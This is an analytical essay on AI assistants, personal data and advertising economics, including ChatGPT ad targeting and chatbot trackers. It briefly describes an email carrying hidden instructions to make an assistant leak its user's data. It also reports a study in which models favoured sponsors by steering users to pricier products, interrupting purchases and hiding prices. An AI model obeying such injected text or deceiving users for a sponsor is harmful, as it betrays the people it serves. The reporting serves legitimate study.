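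*Cachemir* (2026) reports a faster method that takes just under 100 seconds per token to run Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a graphics processor. At that rate, a 256-token reply would take about seven hours. The iPhone took 3.8 seconds for a reply of that length, though with a smaller model.

A compressed model with 8 billion parameters also fits on a phone, where it needs no encryption to keep Ruth's data from the provider. Encrypted computation would be most useful for models too large for her devices, but it would be even slower for those. It is already practical for small tasks. For example, Apple uses it to match a landmark in someone's photo against a database on its servers without learning what the photo shows.

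### What an assistant still has to reveal

An assistant that acts on Ruth's behalf has to share personal information with other people. *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Siri in iOS 27 can use messages, emails and other personal information to answer questions. Suppose Ruth asks an assistant with this kind of access to arrange daytime care for her father. The assistant has to tell the care agency about his dementia in a form the agency can read. Even before it contacts anyone, a web search for dementia care near his address reveals much the same information to the search engine. Both disclosures happen even if the model runs on her phone.

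The assistant can still limit what it passes on. The agency needs the diagnosis but not Ruth's salary or her doubts about the job. But this depends on the model's judgement, which proved unreliable in the CIMemories test, and moving the model into trusted hardware wouldn't change what it writes. An email the assistant reads may also contain hidden instructions from a stranger to send him Ruth's data. The hardware can prove that the approved software is running, but it can't prevent the model from following those instructions.

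Asking Ruth to approve each message before it goes out would catch some of these mistakes. This works best for a few important messages, such as the first one to the care agency. If she had to approve dozens of small requests a day, she would probably start approving everything without reading it.

Answers can also reveal the profile to anyone who sees them. If the assistant tells Ruth to turn the job down because her evenings with her father matter more to her than money, a colleague who glances at her screen learns about her father and her priorities. Even an answer that gives no reasons can reveal private information. If she asks for a working schedule to propose to the new employer, and every version keeps her evenings free and lets her work from home, the employer could guess that someone depends on her. The assistant could disguise this by having her offer to work a few evenings, but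 then the schedule would suit her less.

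## How much is personal data worth to a service funded by advertising?

Trusted hardware can keep a provider from reading Ruth's profile with only a small loss of speed, but a company funded by advertising then can't use that profile to sell ads. How much revenue it would lose is disputed. Most of the research covers ordinary websites, and estimates of the revenue they lose without tracking range from almost nothing to more than half.

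### From a prediction to a price

Websites and apps auction much of their ad space while the page loads. An advertiser's bid depends on how likely the viewer is to buy. Suppose a home care agency makes $60 on each new customer. If it knows nothing about Ruth, it might estimate a 1 in 20,000 chance that one ad will make her a customer, so showing her the ad is worth 0.3 cents. If it knows that her father has dementia, it might estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance, which makes the ad worth 6 cents.

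The publisher doesn't necessarily get the 6 cents. *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) describes auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid or the seller's minimum price, whichever is greater. If a rival agency bids 5 cents for Ruth, the ad sells for 5 cents. The company running the auction keeps a share.

More data can also lower the price. If the only other bidder is a games company and neither bidder knows anything about Ruth, the games company bids 0.4 cents, the agency bids 0.3, and the ad sells for 0.3. If both know that she spends her evenings with her father, the agency bids 6 cents but the games company bids only 0.1, so the price drops to 0.1 unless the seller has set a higher minimum. Better predictions raise revenue only when several advertisers want the same person.

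A service can make these predictions from a profile built for personalization, without collecting more data. The notes that help an assistant advise Ruth about the job would also help it guess whether she'll respond to an ad for home care or for a removal company. Recognizing her again later also lets advertisers limit how often she sees the same ad and learn whether she bought anything afterwards. Advertisers base their next bids on those purchases, so losing that information can reduce bids even for an ad that needed no profile.

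### What publishers lose without tracking

Researchers have mostly studied third-party cookies, small files that let an outside company recognize the same browser on many websites.

Marotta and colleagues produced the best-known low estimate, from millions of ads that one media company sold on 60 websites during a week in May 2016. Ads sold for an average of $1.18 per thousand when the user had a cookie and $0.74 without one. But people without cookies were more likely to be on a phone or to use Apple's Safari browser, which could also affect prices. After adjusting for such differences, they concluded that a cookie raises the publisher's revenue by about 4%, or $0.00008 per ad. Their adjusted averages in dollars, $1.02 with a cookie and $0.93 without, imply a gain closer to 9%. The 4% comes from a version of the analysis that uses logarithms, which gives the most expensive ads less weight.

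*Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue* (Ravichandran and Korula, 2019) reports a randomized test in which Google switched off cookies for a small group of users for 96 days in the middle of 2019. The 500 largest publishers earned 52% less from these users on average, and the median publisher lost 64%. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) also estimates a 52% loss, by comparing ads shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioural advertising with similar ads shown to everyone else. This amounts to about $8.58 in ad spending for each person who opted out.

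A later experiment gives a figure in between. In *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi (2025) analysed over 200 million ads on more than 5,000 publishers' sites and found that removing cookies cut revenue by 29.1%. The published version puts the loss at about 35% worldwide and 66% in the European Union, according to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*, which discloses funding from the Center for Industry Self-Regulation.

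Differences in method explain part of the disagreement. Ravichandran and Korula point out that Marotta and colleagues studied a single company, and that some of the factors they adjusted for may themselves depend on cookies. For example, the analysis adjusts for characteristics of the winning advertiser. If cookies attract advertisers who pay more, that adjustment removes some of the effect the analysis is meant to measure. Google has an interest in a high estimate, but random assignment makes its test more convincing on this point.

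Randomized tests have a different weakness. When 1% of users lose their cookies, advertisers can spend more on the other 99%, which makes the 1% look almost worthless. If everyone lost them, advertisers couldn't shift their spending this way, and the average loss could be smaller. Ravichandran and Korula acknowledge that it could also be larger, since advertisers might move their budgets away from websites altogether.

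Lost revenue can also recover over time. Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues*, followed ad prices for a year after Apple blocked third-party cookies in all iPhone browsers in September 2020. They compared iPhone ads with Android ads on the same American websites. The average website's revenue per iPhone ad fell by only 1.2%, although large sites lost more, and by about June 2021 the two kinds of phone earned roughly the same again. Revenue from desktop computers, where advertisers could still track most people, temporarily rose by 3.7%, which is consistent with advertisers moving money to people they can still track.

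Kircher and colleagues think prices recovered because the industry found other ways to track iPhone users, so the recovery is better news for publishers than for privacy. Their data also covers revenue per ad, not total revenue, so it can't establish that publishers would earn as much if tracking stopped.

### Advertisers, platforms and users

Publishers receive only part of what advertisers pay. The digital rights group EFF cites a 2016 test in which staff at the *Guardian* bought ads in their own newspaper, and as little as 30% of the money reached it. Tracking could therefore be worth a lot to advertisers and the companies in between while adding little to a newspaper's income.

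For advertisers, the best evidence comes from a randomized experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (2025), Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, estimated how advertisers' costs would change if Meta could no longer use data about people's behaviour on other companies' sites and apps to decide who sees an ad. The median cost of winning a customer who wouldn't otherwise have bought would rise from $38.16 to $49.93, or 31%. They also found that small advertisers would be hurt disproportionately.

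After Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, the share of people clicking on the most affected kind of Meta ad fell by 37%, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* by Aridor, Che and colleagues. Online shops that had relied heavily on Meta lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue relative to less dependent shops, depending on the estimation method. The final version of the paper found that the losses fell mainly on smaller shops.

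Google gained from the change because advertisers moved money to it from Meta. UCLA Anderson Review attributes this to Google's many services, such as search, Gmail and YouTube, where it could still observe people without Apple's permission. Restricting the flow of data between companies therefore favours companies that collect a lot themselves. An assistant's provider is one of these companies, because Ruth types her circumstances straight into its app.

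Users benefit from more relevant advertising, and there is some evidence that they notice it. In Google's 2019 test, people without cookies clicked to close ads 21% more often. Users may still value their privacy more than relevance, but none of these studies estimates how much that privacy is worth to them. Only 0.23% of American ads in Johnson and colleagues' data went to people who had opted out, but opting out meant finding a dedicated website through a small icon on an ad, so the low share doesn't prove that users are indifferent to privacy.

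### Google's Privacy Sandbox

In 2019 Google announced a plan to keep personalized advertising while moving much of the data processing onto people's own devices. Its Privacy Sandbox was a set of tools to replace third-party cookies in Chrome, Google's browser. Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, describe how the main advertising tools worked:

- **Topics**, a successor to FLoC, derived broad interests from the sites someone had recently visited. Chrome told advertisers a few of these interests, occasionally with a random one mixed in, but not the sites.
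- **Protected Audience** handled ads for things people had already looked at. If Ruth visited a care agency's site, the agency could have Chrome add her to a group for people interested in home care. When she later read the news, Chrome ran an auction on her device among the advertisers whose groups she belonged to, and showed her the winning ad.
- **Attribution Reporting** matched an ad with a later purchase inside the browser, then sent the advertiser a limited report with noise added.

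The protection was incomplete. Grib and colleagues cite research that identified people by combining their topics over time, and other work that found ways to leak information through Protected Audience.

In the first half of 2024, advertising companies tested the tools on randomly chosen Chrome browsers, overseen by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The table shows how much less publishers earned per ad than with cookies. The Google figures come from the CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025), and the Gu and colleagues figures come from the published version of their study.

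| Test | Loss with neither cookies nor Sandbox | Loss with Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Google Ad Manager | 40% | 27% |
| Google AdSense | 18% | 15% |
| Gu and colleagues | 35% | About 34% |

Google's headline results excluded some traffic that the tools couldn't yet handle, which probably made the results look better. Across all the publishers' and ad sellers' tests, the CMA estimated a loss of around 30% with the Sandbox. Criteo, an advertising company that competes with Google, reported a 60% loss and said ads took more than twice as long to load (AdExchanger's *Criteo The Privacy Sandbox Is Not Ready Yet*).

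Results for advertisers were better. In a trial with more than 2,000 advertisers, the private method of showing people products they had already looked at recovered nearly half of the lost ad performance, according to PPC Land's *Privacy-enhanced retargeting recovers nearly half of ad performance, study finds*. On-device selection could therefore work reasonably well for an advertiser that used it, but too few did for publishers to benefit much, and slow loading limited the benefit further.

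In July 2024, Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies and proposed asking users to choose instead. It dropped that proposal too in April 2025, and on 17 October 2025 it retired most of the Privacy Sandbox. In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) gives Google's reasons as low adoption and industry feedback about the tools' expected value.

Regulators and rivals had worried more about who would control the tools than about whether they worked. The CMA (2025) had feared that Google would take tracking away from its competitors and keep it for itself. Criteo's test suggested that Google Ad Manager's market share could rise from 23% to 83%. Once Google had decided to keep cookies, the CMA released it from its promises about the project. All fifteen respondents to the CMA's consultation objected, and many worried that Google might change its mind again.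 Movement for an Open Web, whose complaint had started the investigation, still called the outcome a victory for the open web (MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*).

Anthony Katsur, who heads the standards body IAB Tech Lab, believes advertisers were never very interested in Google's Privacy Sandbox tools (EMARKETER's *Marketers relieved to see Google ditch Privacy Sandbox*). Grib and colleagues checked the 10,000 most popular websites every week for six months and found that use of most of the tools was shrinking before Google retired them. Three quarters of the sites still used ordinary third-party cookies.

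The trials are weak evidence of how good private advertising could become, because they tested unfinished tools that few companies had adopted, and the CMA thought wider use would have improved the results. The episode is much better evidence about incentives. Companies had little reason to rebuild their systems around a private method that earned less while the old one still worked.

An assistant's provider could introduce on-device ad selection by itself if it had a reason to. It controls the app, the profile and possibly the ad auction, so it wouldn't need thousands of other companies to cooperate.

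### A break-even example

The more money a service would lose by keeping user profiles private, the stronger a reason it would need to do so. In an invented example, an assistant earns $10 per user a year from contextual ads, which it chooses from the current conversation. Using a readable profile of the user to choose ads adds $4. Keeping the profile private costs $1 in extra processing and rules out using it for ads.

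The ordinary design then brings in $14 per user a year, and the private one brings in $10 − $1 = $9. Privacy costs the company $5 per user a year, unless trust, payment or law makes up the difference.

The $4 estimate matters most, and the website studies suggest how much it could vary. Earning $10 instead of $14 is a loss of 29%, close to what Gu and colleagues first found. The table keeps contextual revenue at $10 and processing at $1, and replaces the $4 with other estimates.

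| Source of the estimate | Extra revenue from the profile | Cost of the private design |
|---|---|---|
| Marotta and colleagues (4% gain) | $0.40 | $1.40 |
| The invented example | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| Gu and colleagues, published version (35% loss) | $5.38 | $6.38 |
| Ravichandran and Korula (52% loss) | $10.83 | $11.83 |

If the lowest estimate is right, most of the cost is processing, which is an engineering problem and may get cheaper. The company would give up more than half its revenue if the highest estimate is right.

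None of these estimates makes the private design profitable by itself. If choosing ads on the device recovered half of the $4 in lost ad revenue, the cost would fall from $5 to $3, but even full recovery would leave $1. That $1 cost could become a saving if the assistant ran on people's phones and the company needed fewer servers. If the saving exceeded $4 per user, the private design would earn more even with contextual ads alone.

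At $9 per user instead of $14, the company would earn the same amount only if trust in the private version attracted 56% more users. Charging for that version looks easier, since the company would close the gap if one user in ten paid an extra $50 a year and still saw contextual ads. If a law banned using such profiles for advertising, neither design could earn the $4, and the gap would be only $1.

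### Does a chat need a history?

These estimates could overstate how much personal data is worth to the provider of an AI assistant. A news site has little information about why someone is reading an article, so a record of their past behaviour helps it choose an ad. If Ruth asks an assistant to find daytime care for her father, she has told it what she wants to buy. The provider can show her a care agency's ad without knowing anything else about her.

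*The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (Laub, Miller and Skiera, 2022) studied 42 million ads on websites and 218 million in apps. It found that most of the value of tracking to publishers came from being able to identify the user, and that browsing history added very little.

Search engines are a closer comparison, because people type what they are looking for. In a test of Google's own services without cookies, search ads lost up to 10% of their revenue and YouTube lost between 10% and 20%. But the CMA attributes these losses to poorer measurement of purchases after an ad. Google still had the information it uses to choose ads, so the test doesn't show how much a user's history is worth. It suggests that even an ad matched to a request earns less when the advertiser can't tell whether it worked. A provider could help advertisers measure this without a long-term profile, for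 instance through noisy reports like the Sandbox's.

A user's history would probably matter more when the request has nothing to do with buying. Ruth might ask for help with a birthday poem, which suggests few products beyond flowers and cards. With her profile, the provider could show the care agency's ad next to the poem. How much a profile adds therefore depends on what share of conversations are like the poem rather than the search for care, and on whether people put up with ads unrelated to their requests.

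A provider could measure this by choosing ads from the conversation alone for one random group of users, and from the conversation plus memory for another. The difference in revenue would replace the invented $4 with a real figure. That short-term figure wouldn't include revenue lost later from users who left because an ad had revealed how much the assistant remembered.

Contextual ads also raise privacy problems. Once Ruth has explained her dilemma, the current conversation contains her father's diagnosis, her salary and the city she may move to. An advertiser that pays to reach people discussing dementia care learns that those who click were discussing it.

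### The pressure on free assistants

Companies that run free assistants have to weigh all this while losing money. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it was spending about $2 for every dollar it earned (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly.

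Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once described ads in ChatGPT as a last resort, but OpenAI has since introduced them (AdExchanger's *Google Pulls The Plug On Topics, PAAPI And Other Major Privacy Sandbox*). OpenAI also competes with Google and Meta, which can fund their assistants with profits from their established advertising businesses.

For a service with a billion users, the $5 in the invented example would come to $5 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI would lose nearly $44 billion a year, so $5 billion from profile-based ads would cover only about a ninth of its losses. Contextual ads would bring in $10 billion, twice what the private design gives up. But $5 billion is a lot for a company to give up when it is losing money, especially if the trust it gains may take years to bring in customers.

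## What do assistants with advertising do with conversations?

OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists Canada, Australia and New Zealand as the next countries, followed by the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. By 21 October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

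OpenAI's ad business is still small. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) put annualized ad revenue at $1 billion at the end of August. That is about 2% of OpenAI's total annualized revenue, which Fortune put at about $50 billion at the end of November. It is also less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, compared with the $10 from contextual ads alone that the break-even example assumed. But in August the ads ran in only about 40 countries and on the cheapest plans, so the revenue per person who saw them must be higher.

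### What OpenAI uses to choose an ad

Ads appear below ChatGPT's answers on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads do not appear on the Plus, Pro, business and education plans, in temporary chats, or for accounts that OpenAI believes belong to people under 18. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some features, such as image generation.

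A user who keeps the ads can still switch off their personalization.

| Information | Personalization off | Personalization on |
|---|---|---|
| The current chat | Used | Used, including answers that ChatGPT has personalized |
| General location and language | Used | Used |
| Past chats and memory | Not used | Used, unless the user turns this off separately |
| Ads the user has hidden or clicked | Not used | Used |

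ChatGPT shows contextual ads when personalization is off. When it is on, the ad below Ruth's birthday poem can also draw on what she has told ChatGPT about the job offer, the city she might move to and her evenings with her father.

OpenAI promises that advertisers never see users' chats, memories or names, but its own system uses Ruth's conversation to pick the ad it predicts will work best. The advertiser gets only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. On Nissenbaum's theory, the recipient of Ruth's information is the same but the terms have changed, because she disclosed it to get advice and OpenAI also uses it to choose ads. OpenAI's promise covers who sees the data, so it doesn't settle whether that use is appropriate.

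In its August announcement, OpenAI explains to businesses that these conversations are valuable because people tell ChatGPT what they want to accomplish, "what matters to them, and the constraints they face". That is close to a description of a value profile. OpenAI adds that ads can reflect users' broader interests and preferences where their settings allow it.

Advertisers give OpenAI "context hints", which describe conversations where their product might be relevant. OpenAI treats these as guidance, so a match isn't guaranteed, but a click on an ad with a narrow hint reveals to the advertiser roughly what the user was discussing. The advertiser version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains how to add a label to an ad's link so that the advertiser's site can recognize visitors from ChatGPT.

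OpenAI limits this risk by keeping ads away from conversations about sensitive topics, including health, mental health and politics, so Ruth shouldn't see a care agency's ad below an answer about her father's dementia. But the rule, as OpenAI words it, covers only where ads appear, not whether the diagnosis, once in memory, could influence the ad below the birthday poem.

### What advertisers tell OpenAI

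Advertisers can also give OpenAI information about whom to target. In October 2026 a reporter for the technology news site 404 Media bought two ads in ChatGPT to see how the system worked (Cox, 2026, *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*). Both ads carried a warning that ChatGPT isn't private and a link to an article about contractors who read users' chats. The reporter gave OpenAI a hint to show them to people discussing privacy, AI or current technology. The ad system also had options to target people by email address, phone number or Android advertising ID, a code that identifies a phone to advertisers.

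In *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, Cox (2026) explains that he ran his own ad without using anyone's personal data, so he didn't try targeting people by phone number or email. His test shows that this option exists, but not how well it works. OpenAI documents the option openly.

OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains how an advertiser can upload a list of customers or prospects, after which OpenAI looks for ChatGPT accounts that match. The advertiser can then show ads only to those people, exclude them, or bid more to reach them. For example, a care agency that normally bids up to $4 per click could apply a multiplier of 5 and bid up to $20 per click for people who had asked it for a brochure.

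The addresses on the list can be readable or hashed, which means each is replaced with a code computed from it. The same address always gives the same code, so OpenAI can still recognize its own users on a hashed list, but it can't easily read addresses it doesn't already have. Cox asked whether OpenAI hashes readable lists when it receives them, as he reports Meta does. OpenAI didn't answer that question, but told him it usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours.

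An advertiser on ChatGPT needs at least 25,000 matched users to target a list or bid more for it. The minimum also applies after exclusions, so an advertiser can't upload 25,001 people and exclude all but one to target that person. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that advertisers can't see who matched or pick out specific people.

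An advertiser might still get around the minimum by uploading Ruth's address with those of 25,000 ChatGPT users in other countries, then restricting the campaign to her city. It's unclear from OpenAI's instructions whether the minimum also applies after geographic targeting. Nobody has reported such an attack on ChatGPT, but the Facebook attack that inferred people's sexual orientation also relied on narrow audiences.

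### Following users to other websites

Advertisers also put OpenAI code, called a pixel, on their websites to measure whether ads lead to purchases. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, traced what this code sends. During some visits to ChatGPT, OpenAI creates a random identifier, links it to the user's account and stores it in a cookie that lasts a year. When the same browser later opens an advertiser's page, it sends the cookie back to OpenAI along with details of the page. On Buchodi's phone, this happened on 12 commercial sites, including a furniture shop, a pet shop and a ticket seller.

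In a larger collection of traffic, the page addresses sent to OpenAI included one naming a medical condition, one from a debt service and one for a form about a lawsuit. The code also collected email addresses and phone numbers from some pages and hashed them before sending. OpenAI blocks certain fields, such as passwords, card numbers and diagnoses.

These findings come from a single researcher, who tested only Chrome on Android. Apple's browser rules prevent the cookie from working on iPhones, and only about one ChatGPT session in five created the identifier. The test shows that OpenAI can link a visit to an account, but not that it uses the visit to choose ads. However, the August announcement describes the pixel as important for "measurement and optimization", which suggests it is used for more than counting sales. Buchodi asked OpenAI why its policy lists the cookie under analytics and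 whether people who refuse marketing cookies still get it. OpenAI's support team replied without answering either question.

OpenAI tells users that it chooses ads using "information that stays within ChatGPT", and lists chats, memory, location and responses to ads. The list leaves out anything that advertisers upload, so a user who relied on it would have no reason to suspect that she saw an ad because a shop gave OpenAI her email address.

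It is also unclear whether switching off personalization removes her from these lists. OpenAI advises advertisers not to use the lists in European countries where personalized ads are unavailable, which suggests that they work only with personalization on. But its help page for users mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" separately from the information that depends on the personalization setting.

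### Meta, Google and the others

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to help choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. At launch, users could adjust their ad preferences but couldn't opt out altogether.

Meta promised not to use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to target ads. Unlike OpenAI's rule, this one restricts which topics the system may use, wherever the ad appears. It would cover the dementia, but probably not Ruth's evening visits or her interest in another city, and an advertiser could infer a lot from those. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, complained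 about the plan to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

Google also sells ads in the AI answers on its search pages, and Microsoft has put ads in its assistant, Copilot. Amazon began placing sponsored products in its shopping assistant in 2024, and Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that xAI planned to put ads in Grok's answers. Less is known about how these companies use a person's chat history than about how OpenAI does, because they have published less about it or change their practices often.

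Anthropic took the opposite position, announcing in February 2026 that Claude would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It gave the example of someone who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads would look into possible causes, while one funded by ads would have a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, so this position also helps it compete with OpenAI.

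### Trackers on the chat page

An assistant without ads can still send information to advertising companies. Most commercial websites include code from companies such as Google and Meta that measures traffic or reports which visitors signed up. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) explains why this code collects more on a chatbot's site than on a news site.

When Ruth sends her first question, the assistant gives the conversation a title, perhaps "Job offer and father's dementia". Many sites also use this as the web page's title. Tracking code routinely reads page titles, because on a news site they show which article someone opened. On the assistant's site, the same code sends a summary of Ruth's question to an outside company. If the code also collected her email address when she registered, that company can link the question to her.

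Bekos and colleagues asked each of 42 chatbots an ordinary question and a more sensitive one, such as a request for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood or, on health sites, a question about anxiety and medication. Twenty-one chatbots sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words. Among the 25 general-purpose chatbots, 13 leaked something about the conversation, and 11 of those also gave trackers the user's email address.

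*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of nine major AI assistants and the Android apps of eight. All nine services included code from at least one outside advertising or tracking company, and the study found 44 outside organizations in total. Six of the websites and three of the apps disclosed conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots to outside organizations, often with information that identified the user.

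| Study | Chatbots tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Tracking Conversations* (2026) | 20 | 17 shared information with outside companies, and 15 shared conversation links or identifiers |
| Bekos and colleagues | 42 | 21 shared conversation titles, and 9 shared exact prompts |
| Oliveira and colleagues | 9 | 6 websites and 3 apps shared links, titles, prompts or screenshots |

The services varied a lot in what they disclosed. Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that five websites, including those of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, passed on links to conversations. A link reveals little if only the account's owner can open it, but on some services anyone with the link could read the whole conversation. Grok disclosed the most. When a user shared a conversation, the shared page sent a screenshot and the latest prompt to Google, Meta and TikTok. Perplexity's Android app sent a software-testing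 company the text that users typed.

The IMDEA researchers have no evidence that anyone at the receiving companies read the conversations. Their counts also include data that may never have left the company that runs the assistant. They treated Google's advertising and analytics services as outside companies even on Google's own assistant, and did the same for Microsoft and Meta (Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*). They tested each combination of settings only once, because trial runs had given consistent results. The tests were done in Spain in May 2026, and some providers may have changed their sites since then.

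Refusing cookies helped only partly. Rijo reports that 80.8% of the outside services stayed active after the researchers rejected non-essential cookies. Some of these services do things like monitoring errors, so this figure isn't necessarily the share of leaks that continued. Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie request, which may be one reason they found so many leaks.

Part of the explanation is that AI companies are advertisers themselves. OpenAI says on another help page that it promotes its own products by giving social networks and advertising platforms cookie identifiers, hashed email addresses, and information such as whether someone has signed up for ChatGPT. An assistant that promises not to show ads may still use trackers for the same reason.

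Leaking conversation titles does not improve the answers users receive. Bekos and colleagues describe the collection as an inadvertent side effect of putting ordinary tracking code on an unusual kind of page. A provider could stop much of it by giving every conversation the same page title, without reducing personalization. According to IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), the privacy policies it examined mention advertising trackers but never clearly state that the shared data includes conversations.

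### Can users rely on independent answers?

Ads could compromise an assistant's advice as well as users' privacy. Ruth wants advice that follows her values, while a removal company would prefer her to move. OpenAI promises that ads never influence ChatGPT's answers. The ads run on a separate system, advertisers can't alter or rank the model's answers, and by default the model has no access to the ad below its answer.

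This design stops advertisers from paying for a recommendation, but ads could still bias answers less directly. A company trains its models partly on measurements of how people use them, and some ways of answering bring in more ad revenue than others. If longer conversations or more talk about products earned more money, a company could end up rewarding them in training, even without any advertiser influencing its answers. OpenAI has also promised not to optimize for the time people spend in ChatGPT, but outsiders can't check how it trains its models.

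Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the ad test began and explained her reasons in *The New York Times*. She was concerned that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had "no ulterior agenda", creating "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". She didn't object to advertising as such, and she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles. But she feared that later ones wouldn't, because revenue would give the company a growing reason to override its own rules. She cited Facebook as a precedent, since it once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, and later weakened those promises.

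Hitzig's argument is a prediction, and by early December 2026 the ads had been running for less than ten months, which is a short time to test it. OpenAI has kept the ads separate and labelled, and nobody has shown that they have changed an answer. In March the company reported that the ads had no effect on its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed them. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure whether users are content, but users would be just as content with biased answers if they couldn't detect the bias.

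OpenAI has already loosened its rules around the ads, however. In February, it wrote that if several advertisers were eligible, it would first show the ad most relevant to the chat. Its help page now mentions advertisers' bids as well as relevance. The February announcement described reports on views and clicks, and advertisers can now also measure purchases and upload lists of people. In October, OpenAI added ads during image generation and more measurement tools (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). These changes fit Hitzig's expectation that commercial pressure would act on everything the company hadn't firmly ruled out, though none of them breaks the promise of independent answers.

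Outside researchers could test the promise by asking the same questions from many accounts, some with ads and some without, and comparing the recommendations. The accounts would need to use the same model with the same settings, and researchers would have to keep repeating the test, since finding no difference once would be little evidence about next year's model.

### What models do when they are given a sponsor

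*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave when the company's advertising interest conflicts with the user's interest. Most of the models sacrificed the user's interest in at least some situations. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase to bring up sponsored options 94% of the time, and 24% of the time Qwen 3 Next hid prices that made the sponsor look bad.

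These results show that a model trained to be helpful doesn't reliably protect the user once its operator has another goal. The researchers created the conflict between user and sponsor themselves, though, and newer models may behave differently. The results also don't describe ChatGPT's current ads, because OpenAI doesn't give the model a sponsor to promote. OpenAI's decision to keep ads separate from the model currently protects users, but the company could reverse it.

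A subtler conflict would be harder to detect. In a shopping test, researchers can compare prices and see that the model recommended the worse deal. If an assistant gave slightly more weight to career opportunities when advising people like Ruth, each answer could still look reasonable. Researchers could detect the bias only by comparing answers across many users or against a record of what each user valued.

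### Does personal data make an assistant more persuasive?

If an assistant served a sponsor, a profile of the user might help it change the user's mind. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans debate a social or political question online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent received a few facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation.

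When GPT-4 had those facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the debates in which the two weren't equally persuasive. The odds that a participant moved towards the opponent's view were 81.2% higher than in a debate between two people without such information. Without the facts, GPT-4 did about as well as the human opponents. Half a dozen facts is far fewer than ChatGPT's memory can hold, and none was a direct measure of values.

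*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found that personal data mattered less. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to 19 language models about political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive, while personalization added much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

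The studies differ in format and in how they used the personal data, so they don't directly contradict each other. The larger one is the better guide to the typical effect because it covers many more people, models and issues. Both studies tested political opinions, not purchases or decisions like Ruth's. A profile might matter more when the best argument depends on someone's circumstances. For example, a removal company's message would probably work better on Ruth if it mentioned good care homes in the new city, and only someone who knew about her father would think of that.

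If training and instructions matter more than personal data, as the larger study suggests, a company that wanted to steer Ruth could do much of it without a profile, using only what she typed that day. Keeping her 19 numbers on her phone would make the steering less precise but wouldn't prevent it.

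## Can law, subscriptions or user-held profiles change the incentive to collect?

In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with Meta AI to choose ads in "most regions", and said it hoped to add the rest soon (Meta, 2025). MediaPost's *Meta To Sell Targeted Ads Based On User Interactions With Chatbot* lists the exceptions as the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and attributes them to stricter privacy laws. Meta had a commercial reason to use the chats there too, so the law is the most likely explanation for the difference.

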